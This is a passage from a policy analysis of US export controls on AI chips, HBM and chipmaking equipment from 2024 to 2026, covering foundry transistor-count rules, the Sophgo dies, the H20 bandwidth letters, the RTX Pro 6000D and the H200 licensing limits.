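Meeting any one of these tests is enough. BIS said little about why it chose 3,000 vias, but the test probably covers factories that make dies for HBM and leave the stacking to another company. A single die might fall below the density limit, but thousands of vertical connections would still show that it was made for stacking. BIS also corrected a unit in the December text, which told exporters to measure density in gigabytes although the limit was in gigabits. Taken literally, that instruction would have made memory appear one-eighth as dense as it was.

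### Gaps in the equipment controls

In December, BIS also added tools for making HBM to its list of controlled equipment. One new entry covers machines that etch holes for through-silicon vias at least ten times as deep as they are wide, if the machines also meet requirements for speed and uniformity. BIS believed that this ratio separates advanced packaging from older processes, which it did not want to control. Another entry covers machines that remove silicon from the back of a wafer to expose the finished vias.

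AI Frontiers identifies several gaps. The rule does not cover equipment for hybrid bonding, which joins dies directly, making the stack thinner and reducing its power use. Current HBM does not need hybrid bonding, but future generations probably will, so a control would have its main effect several years from now. Dutch and Japanese companies can also still sell older lithography machines to China. Factories can use these machines to make dies with finer features than the machines were designed for by printing each layer in several steps, though this is slower and causes more defects.

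The most disputed gap is CXMT's absence from the 140 companies that BIS added to the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. AI Frontiers attributes the omission to pressure from Japan on behalf of the equipment maker Tokyo Electron, which earns 45% of its revenue in China. It also cites an analysis that CXMT probably has enough equipment to produce HBM through 2026 or 2027.

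The January rule made CXMT's omission from the Entity List less important. It extended BIS's authority over foreign-made equipment to any factory in a D:5 country that produces advanced DRAM, whether or not its owner is listed. But this control depends on the seller knowing what the factory makes, and industry sources told CSIS that Chinese chipmakers had deceived American suppliers through shell companies and partner firms. If CXMT were on the list, a seller would need a licence to supply it with American goods regardless of what the factory made. Listing CXMT would still have little effect on equipment that Tokyo Electron ships from Japan, because Japan is exempt from most of the new foreign direct product rules and decides on those exports itself.

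## January 2025 onward: transistor counts and packaging checks at foundries

Most chip designers own no factory. They send a file with the layout of a die to a foundry such as TSMC, which prints the layout on silicon wafers. The foundry knows the process and the size of each die. It may not know how many of the dies will share a package, what memory will sit beside them or how fast the product will run. The customer can simply tell the foundry that the chip is below the thresholds of ECCN 3A090.

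BIS (2025) acknowledged that the warning sign it had given foundries in October 2023, HBM together with more than 50 billion transistors, didn't work well. Chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors can reach the thresholds, so foundries had no guidance for those orders. Contracts may forbid a foundry to examine a customer's confidential design file, and even with the file it can be hard to work out a chip's performance. If another company does the packaging, the foundry may never see the finished product.

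### Sophgo and the dies in Huawei's processors

In October 2024 TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910B processors and found a die made by TSMC, which had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 because of US export controls. The die matched one that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with the bitcoin-mining machine maker Bitmain. TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo and informed the US government. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei.

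CSIS later estimated that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, put the number at nearly three million. Each Ascend 910C uses two dies, so even the lower estimate would be enough for a million processors, or five years of Huawei's own production at the rate the head of BIS estimated for 2025.

The old warning sign was of little use against such an order because a bare die has no HBM attached. A foundry that sells only the die sees at most one of the two features that BIS had told it to look for in combination.

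In November 2024 BIS sent TSMC an is-informed letter that stopped shipments of AI chips made at 7 nanometres or below to Chinese customers. In January 2025 it added Sophgo and other organisations in China and Singapore to the Entity List. These steps covered one foundry and a list of known buyers. To address front companies it had not yet identified, BIS issued a rule for all foundries, which took effect on January 16, 2025, with compliance required from January 31.

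### The presumption

The rule reverses the burden of proof. When a foundry or packaging company (OSAT) wants to export a logic chip made at the 16/14-nanometre node or below, or with non-planar transistors, it must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. The presumption about data centres stops a customer from using the exclusion for gaming products by describing an AI chip as a games console part.

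The presumption binds only foundries and OSATs. A shop exporting finished phones does not have to prove anything about the processors inside.

A foundry or OSAT can overcome the presumption with a data sheet from a trusted designer. The data sheet must give the chip's TPP and performance density and show that it is outside 3A090.a. BIS initially approved 33 designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Alphabet and Taiwan's MediaTek, and less obvious ones such as Boeing and the payments company Block. It also created a temporary category of "authorised" designers, which are based in Taiwan or partner countries and which BIS has not yet vetted.

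If the designer is in neither group, the exporter can rely on the chip's packager to attest that the finished package is below a transistor limit. The packager must be either the foundry, working outside Macau and Country Group D:5, or one of 24 approved OSATs. The foundries TSMC, Samsung and Intel are also on the OSAT list. BIS does not accept companies based in a D:5 country, or owned from one, on either list.

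An exporter that cannot use any of these routes needs a licence wherever 3A090.a requires one. BIS expected 375 more licence applications a year as a result.

Under this system, Sophgo could not have supplied the data sheet itself, because it was based in China. TSMC would have had to either package the dies itself or rely on an approved OSAT, and whoever did the packaging would have had to count the transistors.

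### Counting transistors

The limits depend on the year in which the shipment is completed and, from 2027, on whether the package contains HBM:

| Year of shipment | Package with HBM | Package without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | below 30 billion | below 30 billion |
| 2027 | below 30 billion | below 35 billion |
| 2028 | below 30 billion | no higher limit stated |
| 2029 or later | below 30 billion | below 40 billion |

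BIS presumably meant the limit of 35 billion transistors to continue through 2028, but the rule's text applies it only to shipments "completed in 2027". In a worse error, another passage instructs foundries to presume that chips below the limits are controlled, whereas BIS's explanation of the rule refers to chips above them.

The foundry or OSAT does not need to know the true number of transistors. It can use an estimate:

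approximated transistor count = transistors per mm² that the process can fit × die area in mm²

It then adds up the transistor counts for every advanced-process logic die in the package, much as in the performance density calculation.

One example is Xiaomi's XRING O1, a phone processor that TSMC makes in a 3-nanometre process. Xiaomi gives its area as 109 square millimetres and its transistor count as 19 billion. If the process can fit about 215 million transistors per square millimetre, the estimated transistor count is 109 × 215 million, or about 23 billion. The estimate is higher than the true count because no real chip fills its whole area at the maximum density, but it is below 30 billion, so the chip passes.

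An AI die of 600 square millimetres, made in a 7-nanometre process with a maximum density of about 91 million transistors per square millimetre, has an estimated 55 billion transistors, far above the limit. The designer could split it into four dies of 150 square millimetres, each with under 14 billion transistors, but if all four go into one package, the total is still 55 billion.

For a die close to the limit, the foundry or OSAT may instead use standard design software to count the transistors in the layout file. This gives a lower and more accurate number, but some contracts bar access to the file.

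The estimated transistor count thus depends largely on area and process. A limit of 30 billion transistors allows about 330 square millimetres of silicon on the 7-nanometre process and about 140 on the 3-nanometre process. A designer can always get under the limit by making the chip smaller.

### How well the count stands in for performance

A package below the transistor limit can still meet the thresholds in 3A090. If those thresholds define an "advanced" AI chip, BIS was too optimistic when it wrote that a package confirmed to be below the limit is "very unlikely" to be one. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of about 15,800, or nearly 200 TPP per billion transistors. A chip with the same design and 30 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 5,900, well above the threshold of 4,800. Because the H100's design does so much arithmetic for its size, about 8 billion transistors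 would be enough to reach a TPP of 1,600 and fall under 3A090.a.2.

Even the older A100 has this problem, though barely. If it were cut from 54 billion transistors to 30 billion, it would have a TPP of about 2,800 and a performance density just above 5.92.

Passing the transistor count only removes the presumption. A chip that meets the thresholds still needs a licence, and a foundry that knows it meets them cannot rely on a packager's statement. But the rule exists because foundries often don't know, so a dishonest designer could have used the packaging route for chips with up to about a third of an H100's arithmetic speed.

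The transistor limit also stops chips that BIS's other rules would allow. Nvidia's L2 is outside 3A090, but its die has nearly 36 billion transistors. Nvidia can use a data sheet to show that the chip is outside 3A090, while an unlisted designer with the same chip would have needed a licence.

A better proxy would need information about what the transistors do. BIS preferred facts that someone other than the customer can check. The foundry already knows its own process, and it can find out the transistor count by asking the packager. A rough measure that is hard to falsify may well catch more disguised orders than a precise one that depends on the customer's honesty.

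The transistor count does not limit memory bandwidth either. Until the end of 2026, a package with 29 billion transistors passes whether it has no HBM or six stacks of it. A designer could use the packaging route for a chip with modest computing power and very fast memory if it could get the HBM, which BIS began controlling separately in December 2024.

### Why the packager does the counting

A packaged chip's performance depends on what is packaged with each die. BIS described how a customer would likely exploit this, by ordering a die with a transistor count just below the warning level and then hiring an OSAT to combine it with others in a package above the thresholds. The foundry has done nothing visibly wrong, and the OSAT may know nothing about the design.

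The company that packages a chip has to know how many dies it contains and whether it includes HBM. BIS considered a foundry's attestation especially reliable if the foundry does the packaging itself, since it then doesn't have to rely on the customer for information about the finished product.

The arrangement works only if the packager is honest, so BIS vetted the OSATs individually. Chinese packaging companies could not qualify. A Chinese designer that wanted to use TSMC's advanced processes therefore had to send its dies to an approved packager, even for a phone chip, or apply for a licence.

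The check also applies only to each package separately. Someone can package eight small chips individually, with 29 billion transistors in each, and connect them on a circuit board, and every package will pass. The slower links make the result worse than one large processor, but it could be good enough for some inference work.

### Why the limit rises

Phone and laptop processors gain transistors with every new process, so a fixed limit would eventually cover ordinary consumer goods, as the computer thresholds did in the 1990s. BIS did not explain the schedule in detail, but the schedule's structure suggests that the agency wanted to leave room for this growth. Only packages without HBM get the higher limits, which excludes nearly all leading data-centre AI chips but not phone and laptop processors.

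Whether the limit leaves enough room depends on how fast phone chips' transistor counts grow. Apple's count grew about 17% a year, from 11.8 billion in the A14 in 2020 to 19 billion in the A17 Pro in 2023. If Xiaomi's chips grew at that rate from 19 billion in 2025, they would reach 30 billion in 2028 and 40 billion in early 2030. The schedule would have covered them for several years, though with less room if the foundry uses the quick estimate, which gives a count about a fifth higher.

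A published schedule lets designers plan ahead, unlike the old practice of raising the limit whenever the industry complained. But the limit could end up too high or too low if chips develop differently from the forecast. The step from 30 to 40 billion transistors also permanently loosens the limit for AI chips that use GDDR memory instead of HBM, as well as for phone chips.

### Designers who vouch for themselves

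BIS could not vet every legitimate designer before the rule took effect, so it let designers based in Taiwan or partner countries act as authorised designers if neither they nor their owners were located in Macau or a D:5 country. These designers can overcome the presumption with their own data sheets, and no transistor limit applies to them.

In return, they give the foundry information about themselves and their chips, which it passes to BIS every quarter with product names and quantities. The foundry also fills in a form about the customer, with questions including whether the quantity fits the company's size, whether the final destination is a freight forwarder, and whether the customer is paying more than the market price. If an answer is suspicious and the foundry cannot resolve the concern, it must investigate before going ahead.

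This is the weakest part of the system. A front company in Taiwan or Europe with well-hidden owners could submit a false data sheet for a chip of any size, and the safeguards are mostly paperwork. BIS argued that companies in these places are less likely to lie because their governments also want to prevent diversion. BIS also intended the category to shrink. From April 13, 2026, a designer would have had to apply for approved status, and its authorised status would have lasted only 180 days after it applied.

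Six days before that deadline, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved it to December 31, 2026, to give designers more time to apply and BIS more time to process applications. BIS expected the extension to produce 20 more approved designers.

Under the text, the 180 days still run from the application date. On a literal reading, a company that applied in May 2026 would lose its authorised status as soon as the new deadline passed, while one that applied on the last day would keep it until June 29, 2027. BIS's summary suggests that the agency meant to give all applicants 180 days after the deadline.

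### Who answers for a disguised order

Reuters reported in April 2025 that the Commerce Department was investigating TSMC over the dies it had made before the new rule, and that the company could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. The maximum penalty is twice the value of the transactions, so a penalty of that size would imply at least $500 million worth of dies. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020 and was cooperating with the department.

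BIS can impose civil penalties without proving intent, but how much blame TSMC deserves is debatable. In TSMC's defence, BIS itself found that its earlier guidance had not let foundries determine with certainty whether a chip was controlled. But TSMC knows better than anyone what large 7-nanometre dies are for, so an order for millions of them from a little-known Chinese designer should have prompted questions even without a formal warning sign.

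The foundry rule also lost some of its reach soon after it took effect. BIS had written it to work with the AI Diffusion Rule, issued the same week, which would have required licences for 3A090.a chips worldwide. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says this left it unclear which of the Diffusion Rule's restatements of earlier guidance still applied.

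Under the worldwide requirement, a foundry that presumed a chip to be controlled would have needed a licence or an exception to ship it to a front company in Malaysia. Without the requirement, the presumption had little effect on its own, because exports to Malaysia did not need a licence based on destination. A Chinese parent company would still have triggered a licence requirement, but the foundry would have known only if it discovered the parent.

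### November 2026: two routes close

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. It controls data centres abroad that rent computing power to Chinese companies. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

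The amendment to the foundry rule covers the same countries. A packager's transistor count no longer overcomes the presumption if the designer or its ultimate parent is located in one of these five countries or in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in the South Korean trade newspaper ETNews, describes the scheme that BIS wanted to stop, in which Chinese investors set up a company in Southeast Asia, divide an AI chip into pieces below the transistor limit and have a Korean or Taiwanese foundry make them.

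| Designer's location and ownership | Data sheet from a trusted designer | Packager's transistor count |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan or a partner country | yes, if approved or authorised | yes |
| Malaysia, Singapore and the three others | only if BIS approves the designer | closed since November 2026 |
| China | not available | closed since November 2026 |

This leaves Chinese designers no way to overcome the presumption. Every advanced logic chip that a foreign foundry makes for them, whatever its size or purpose, needs a licence unless an exception applies. BIS designed the transistor count for customers whose data sheets it did not trust, but it no longer uses the count for those it trusted least. The test still helps small designers in Taiwan or Europe that BIS has not approved, which are the least likely to be fronts for Huawei.

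The change makes evasion harder because splitting a chip into small dies no longer helps. Its main drawback is that it also affects harmless chips. Xiaomi's phone processor, with 23 billion transistors, passed the transistor-count check on November 18 but needed a licence the next day, although the chip had not changed.

### TSMC, Samsung and their customers

TSMC reacted within a day. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), carrying a Reuters report that cites two people familiar with the matter, says the company halted affected orders at 16 nanometres and below for customers without US licences. TSMC's guidance generally limits affected Chinese designers to 28- and 40-nanometre processes, and only for chips without HBM or advanced packaging.

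These last conditions go further than the presumption, which does not apply to chips made with TSMC's 28- and 40-nanometre processes. TSMC has good reason to be cautious, given the Sophgo investigation and the difficulty of knowing what a customer will build. It also told staff to check customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes, including for orders placed through companies in Taiwan, the United States, Europe and Japan.

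Some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process until November 19, according to another Reuters source, though Reuters could not verify how. If they used the packaging route lawfully, their chips must have been fairly weak. By the quick estimate, a 7-nanometre chip with fewer than 30 billion transistors can measure up to about 330 square millimetres, and a data-centre chip of that size stays outside 3A090 only if its TPP is below 1,600, a tenth of the H100's. Losing such chips would hurt Chinese companies less than losing the H20. If the designers had understated what their chips could do, BIS cut off a much more valuable supply of chips.

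Samsung has also paused some shipments. 박 (2026), in *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*, relays a Financial Times report that names two of Samsung's Chinese customers, Baidu's AI chip business Kunlun and TikTok's owner ByteDance. Not all their orders have stopped, and the volume is unknown. An industry source told the newspaper that the US government would probably approve phone chips, but that waiting for licences could seriously disrupt production.

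The change has also affected customers outside China. Faisal (2026), in *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China*, cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC paused shipments to several non-Chinese designers while it reviewed their compliance. This account is second-hand, but it is consistent with TSMC's new ownership checks, which take time even when the customer is eligible.

The concern in South Korea is lost business. Six of the 24 approved OSATs are Korean: Samsung, Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, SFA Semicon and Steco. According to 이, smaller designers without approved status had been the main users of the packaging routes. A place on the OSAT list was valuable because it let packagers offer these customers a way around licensing, which they can no longer do for customers in China and Southeast Asia. Samsung's foundry is exposed both as the manufacturer of the dies and as an approved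 packager. The revenue at stake depends mainly on how quickly BIS issues licences for ordinary chips. Companies can send BIS comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, but it applies in the meantime.

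## 2025: bandwidth limits on finished chips

The foundry checks apply to chips that Chinese companies design, so in early 2025 a Chinese company could still buy Nvidia's H20, a finished chip with fast memory. BIS stopped those sales in April by requiring a licence for finished chips based on their memory bandwidth. It imposed the requirement by letter, without publishing a rule.

### The April letters

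On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, to other D:5 countries, or to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of those countries. According to Nvidia's securities filing, the requirement also covered "any other circuits achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and on April 14 it added that the requirement would last indefinitely. AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025) reports a new licence requirement with the same geographical scope for the MI308, AMD's chip for the Chinese market.

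Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* concludes that both companies had received is-informed letters. The law firm thinks BIS wanted to act quickly and prevent stockpiling while it worked on a new policy. The rush to buy HBM in December 2024 had shown that risk. Chinese companies had ordered $16 billion worth of H20s, and Nvidia had delivered only part of that. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales between late January and April 9.

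The letter gave Nvidia no grace period. The company could not ship another $2.5 billion worth of H20s that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales in the next. At $12,000 per chip, the two amounts together equal roughly 875,000 H20s. Nvidia first estimated its charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments at up to $5.5 billion, but the final charge was $4.5 billion. AMD estimated a charge of up to $800 million and later reported one of about that size (AMD, 2025).

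The supercomputer risk is an odd reason for limiting bandwidth. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). The definition does not include memory bandwidth. BIS probably cited this risk for a legal reason. IFP had pointed out that the supercomputer rule already allowed BIS to stop H20 shipments by letter, so the agency did not have to write a new rule first. Limiting bandwidth makes more sense if BIS's real concern was inference.

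### Three limits, one of them combined

BIS did not publish the limits. They became known through Intel, which told Chinese customers that some of its own AI chips now needed licences. investingLive relays a summary of the Financial Times report on this notice, which gives three limits:

- 1,400 GB/s or more of total DRAM bandwidth
- 1,100 GB/s or more of input and output bandwidth
- 1,700 GB/s or more for the two added together

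TrendForce's *Intel Reportedly Faces New U.S. AI Chip Crackdown on China* (2025) gives the same numbers but takes them from the same newspaper report. Better confirmation came later, when Nvidia designed a chip just below the first limit.

Reaching any one of the limits was enough to require a licence. The report says the H20 far exceeds them, which is true of its memory bandwidth and of the total. But its links to other GPUs carry 900 GB/s, and a standard PCIe 5.0 connection to the host computer adds 128 GB/s, counting both directions. The sum of 1,028 GB/s is below the input and output limit, so that limit alone would not have covered the H20.

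Without the combined limit, a designer could have sold a chip just under both of the other limits, with nearly 2,500 GB/s in total. Under the combined limit, a chip with 1,399 GB/s of memory bandwidth can have only about 300 GB/s of link bandwidth, and one with 1,099 GB/s of link bandwidth can have only about 600 GB/s of memory bandwidth.

This makes it harder for buyers to compensate for slow memory by spreading a model over more chips, though how much harder depends on the task. If eight chips share a Llama model with 70 billion weights and split every matrix between them, each chip sends about 4.6 MB per token. When the chips generate an answer for one user, sending this data takes less than a tenth of a millisecond per token even over PCIe, and fixed delays matter more. For a 10,000-token prompt, each chip sends 46 GB, which takes 0.1 seconds over the H20's links, 0.3 seconds over 300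 GB/s links and 0.7 seconds over PCIe. The combined limit does little to slow a single long answer, but it slows prompt processing and large batches considerably.

### What gets lost when the limit is in a letter

Nobody outside the companies and the government could look up the limits. Read literally, Nvidia's filing suggests that a chip needed a licence only if it matched the H20's bandwidth, so a chip with 3,900 GB/s of memory bandwidth might have seemed safe. Intel's notice put the limit at about a third of that. *Nvidia to launch cheaper Blackwell AI chip for China* (Mo and Potkin, 2025) cites an estimate of 1,700 to 1,800 GB/s by the investment bank Jefferies. Analysts may have mistaken the combined limit for the memory limit.

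Intel's notice, as reported, also lacks definitions. It doesn't specify whether "input and output" counts both directions or includes the connection to the host, and either choice could change a chip's status. Biren's case had shown that even a published transfer rate could leave room for dispute.

Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* quoted a Commerce Department spokesperson as saying that the new requirements covered the H20, the MI308 "and their equivalents". But no regulation defined an equivalent, so a small chip designer that had not received a letter could not tell from the published rules that its product might be one.

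The secrecy also confused the policy debate. In early April, the press reported that the administration had dropped its plan to restrict the H20 after Jensen Huang attended a dinner with President Trump. In a letter dated April 15 and published by the Senate Banking Committee, Senator Warren criticised this pause and urged the Commerce Department to act. At about the same time, IFP recommended that BIS send Nvidia an is-informed letter, although BIS had already sent one on April 9.

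### The RTX Pro 6000D

Nvidia first considered a slower H20, but Huang said in May that the H20's Hopper architecture could not be modified further. Fast memory stacks had little use under the new limit, since two HBM3 stacks at full speed already provide 1,638 GB/s. According to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Expected to Launch RTX PRO 6000 Special Edition* (2025), Nvidia had planned to use HBM in its next chip for China but switched to GDDR7. Mo and Potkin's sources said the new chip would not use TSMC's CoWoS packaging either, so the bandwidth limit had also led Nvidia to drop advanced packaging from its chip for China.

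The result was the RTX Pro 6000D, also called the RTX 6000D. *Nvidia's new RTX6000D chip for China finds little favor with major firms* (Reuters, carried by CP24, 2025) gives its memory bandwidth as 1,398 GB/s. The full RTX Pro 6000 has a 512-bit memory bus and about 1,790 GB/s of bandwidth. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new RTX 6000D appears in teardown* reports that the Chinese version has a 448-bit bus and 84 GB of memory, compared with 96 GB in the full version.

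The narrower bus alone did not bring the card below 1,400 GB/s, the bandwidth at which a licence is required. At the full card's 28 gigabits per second per line, 448 lines carry 1,568 GB/s, so Nvidia must have slowed the lines too. At 25 gigabits per second they would carry exactly 1,400 GB/s, so the reported 1,398 GB/s implies a rate a fraction of a percent below 25.

The card also had to comply with the arithmetic thresholds of October 2023. Club386's *Nvidia RTX 6000D teardown shows 84GB VRAM using 3GB memory chips* lists it at 97 trillion operations per second, apparently in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which makes its TPP at least 3,100. With a die of about 750 square millimetres, a data-centre chip at that level would be controlled, but a workstation card would not. The card's name suggests a workstation product, but TweakTown describes it as passively cooled and aimed at servers. If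 the figures are right, Nvidia needed either the exclusion for products not meant for data centres or the NAC licence exception.

The same speed shows how poorly the bandwidth limits fit the supercomputer risk. It takes about 2,060 of these cards to reach BIS's supercomputer threshold in 32-bit arithmetic, compared with about 4,550 H20s.

For decode, the card is far worse than the H20 and also poor value. The table uses the reported prices, and its last column uses the 70-billion-weight model with 8-bit weights from earlier calculations.

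| Chip | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Price in China | Price per GB/s | Ceiling for one user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 96 GB | 4,000 GB/s | $10,000–12,000 | $2.50–3.00 | 57 tokens/s |
| RTX Pro 6000D | 84 GB | 1,398 GB/s | about $7,000 | $5.00 | 20 tokens/s |
| RTX 5090 (grey market) | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | about $3,500 | $1.95 | model does not fit |

The 6000D costs 1.7 to 2 times as much per unit of bandwidth as the H20. After the model is loaded, the 6000D has 14 GB left for attention caches, enough for about ten users with 4,000 tokens each, while the H20 has room for nearly twice as many users. A larger model needs several cards, and Tom's Hardware's *Exploring the RTX Pro 6000D, Nvidia's China-only GPU* points out that they have to communicate over PCIe or a network because they lack NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs.

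The United States does not allow Nvidia to sell the RTX 5090, a gaming card, in China, but Chinese buyers could get it easily. Reuters' sources said it outperformed the 6000D in tests. Some resellers removed its main disadvantage by fitting it with more memory, up to 128 GB according to Tom's Hardware. The lawful 6000D was therefore competing with smuggled chips that were not held to the bandwidth limit.

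### The dispute over inference chips

IFP and Senator Warren argued for controlling the H20 mainly because inference was becoming more important. IFP cited a forecast that inference would use 4.5 times as much computing power as training by 2026. Several other lawmakers had called for similar restrictions since January, and the AI developer Anthropic had done so in a March submission to the White House.

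IFP also argued that because Nvidia could sell every chip it made, each H20 took up manufacturing capacity that could have produced a better chip for an American or allied customer. Warren added that OpenAI could not get enough chips and that start-ups were probably worse off. She also objected that several of the Chinese companies buying H20s had ties to the military.

The capacity argument is stronger for future production than for chips already made. Nvidia said in its *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call* that the H20 had no market outside China, which would mean that stopping exports wasted the existing stock. Three months later, however, it reported selling about $650 million worth of H20s to a customer outside China. The argument barely applies to the 6000D, which uses neither HBM nor CoWoS, the inputs in shortest supply.

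IFP suggested two ways to write a permanent rule. BIS could restrict any data-centre chip packaged with HBM if the HBM would need a licence when sold separately, or it could set a limit on memory bandwidth. The first option was simpler because BIS already had the definitions, but it would have allowed a GDDR7 card at any speed, including the full RTX Pro 6000. It would also have covered a chip with a single HBM3 stack and only 819 GB/s. The April letters followed the second option and also covered the links between chips.

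Nvidia repeated its warning that the controls would help Huawei, and Huang said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% before the 2022 controls to 50%. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said in the *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that the company wanted to "win the support of every developer" and that American technology could become the world standard if American companies were free to compete. She added that each licensed sale would benefit the American economy.

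The fall in market share supports the claim that Nvidia lost customers because of the controls, although Huawei still could not supply as many chips in 2025. The point about developers is harder to dismiss, because programs written for Nvidia's CUDA software do not run on Huawei's chips without extra work. But this dependence on CUDA also makes a licence requirement more effective in the short term. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek gave up training its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips because of unstable performance and poor communication between chips. The United States can exploit the dependence by withholding chips or preserve it by selling them, and most of the dispute is about which is worth more.

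### Licences return and Beijing objects

In July 2025, Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the H20 in China again and that the US government had promised to grant the licences. It also introduced a "fully compliant" RTX Pro chip for China. Fortune (2025) links the change to a truce in the trade war. S&P Global reports that the government had also lifted its restrictions on exports of chip-design software to China on July 2, and that lawmakers urged Trump to reconsider the H20 decision. The technical limits did not change. The H20 still had almost three times the permitted memory bandwidth, but the government now intended to approve its sale.

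According to Fortune (2025), the administration announced in August that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain AI chips to approved Chinese buyers if the US government received 15% of the proceeds. This unusual condition raises a constitutional question, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Kress said on August 27 that some customers had licences but that Nvidia had shipped nothing under them, and that the government had not published a regulation on the payment. Nvidia left the H20 out of its forecast, although it thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of the chips in the quarter if the political problems were resolved.

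Chinese authorities had summoned Tencent, ByteDance and other companies to explain why they were buying H20s, and had expressed concern about information security. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any means of remote access or control. On September 15, China accused Nvidia of breaking the country's anti-monopoly law.

The RTX Pro 6000D began shipping that same week. Reuters reported that demand was lukewarm and that some large companies had chosen not to order, although JPMorgan had expected Nvidia to produce 1.5 million of the chips in the second half of the year. China's internet regulator then told companies to stop testing the 6000D and cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of the chips.

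Tom's Hardware suggests that the regulator's order may be the real reason for the weak demand. However, Reuters' sources had already complained about the price and performance, and the chip's cost per unit of bandwidth supports their complaint. Many buyers were also still hoping for the H20 and for a faster chip that Washington had not yet approved. Because they expected the government to relax its limits, a chip that complied with the existing ones was harder to sell.

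Nvidia earned only about $60 million from the H20 licences, according to its annual report. At $10,000 to $12,000 each, that is 5,000 to 6,000 chips, less than half a percent of what Chinese companies had ordered in early 2025. From September on, Beijing did more than the American bandwidth limits to keep these chips out of China. That weakens Nvidia's claim that looser controls would keep Chinese customers, at least while their government wants them to buy domestic chips. It doesn't show that the April letters were right either, since Beijing might have hesitated to turn away American chips if it had not expected Washington to cut them off again.

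### From the B30A to the H200

Chinese companies were hoping for the B30A, a chip based on Nvidia's newer Blackwell architecture. Reuters reported that it would have up to six times the H20's performance at about twice the price. Tom's Hardware lists it with NVLink connections and 144 GB of HBM3E, a faster version of HBM3. If "performance" means arithmetic speed, the chip's TPP would be up to about 14,000, close to the H100's and about three times the 2023 threshold.

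Nvidia's earlier chips for China, the A800, H20 and 6000D, each stayed below the limits that Nvidia knew of when it designed them. The B30A exceeded the arithmetic threshold by a wide margin, so it could reach China only if the government granted licences.

Trump said in August that he might accept a Blackwell chip with 30 to 50 percent less performance. The B30A roughly matched that description, since it reportedly had one processor die instead of the full product's two. But halving a chip does little to limit a customer who can buy twice as many and connect them with fast links. Nvidia argued for the B30A as it had for the H20, saying that American companies should compete for Chinese developers. The objections to the H20 applied even more strongly to the B30A, because it would have been good at training as well as inference.

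The administration did not approve the B30A. On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could instead sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the revenue going to the US government, and that the arrangement excluded Blackwell chips. The H200 is older than the B30A, but it has the H100's full arithmetic speed and 4,800 GB/s of memory bandwidth, 3.4 times the limit in Intel's notice eight months earlier. BIS published the policy as a rule in January 2026.

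## 2026: the H200 ceiling and the data-centre threshold

The January 2026 rule did not free the H200 from licensing. Its TPP of 15,832 is more than three times the 4,800 threshold in ECCN 3A090, so every sale to China still needs a licence. But BIS now considers an application case by case if the chip is below both of these limits:

- a TPP of 21,000
- total DRAM bandwidth of 6,500 GB/s

BIS still presumes denial for a chip that reaches either limit. The memory bandwidth limit was the first published one for finished AI chips. It came nine months after the unpublished limit in the April 2025 letters and is 4.6 times as high.

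### Limits fitted to two products

BIS names two qualifying chips, the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The table also includes Nvidia's next-generation B200, with its commonly published speeds.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 GB/s | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,918 | 6,000 GB/s | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 8,000 GB/s | No |

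The MI325X performs 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which puts its TPP 0.4% under the limit. It would have failed a rounder limit of 20,000. Limits of 16,000 TPP and 5,000 GB/s would have been enough for the H200, so BIS evidently wanted AMD to have a chip to sell as well. It chose numbers just high enough to let the MI325X through, after setting the 2022 limits at round numbers just low enough to catch the A100.

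The limits allow a chip better than either product. A maker could increase an H200's memory bandwidth by up to 35% without reaching 6,500 GB/s. The limits don't include performance density, and BIS set no maximum for memory capacity or for the links between chips, although applicants have to report both.

### Counting every path to memory

Total DRAM bandwidth includes HBM inside the package and GDDR outside it. Nvidia had already switched from HBM to GDDR7 for the RTX Pro 6000D, so a limit on HBM alone would have been easy to avoid.

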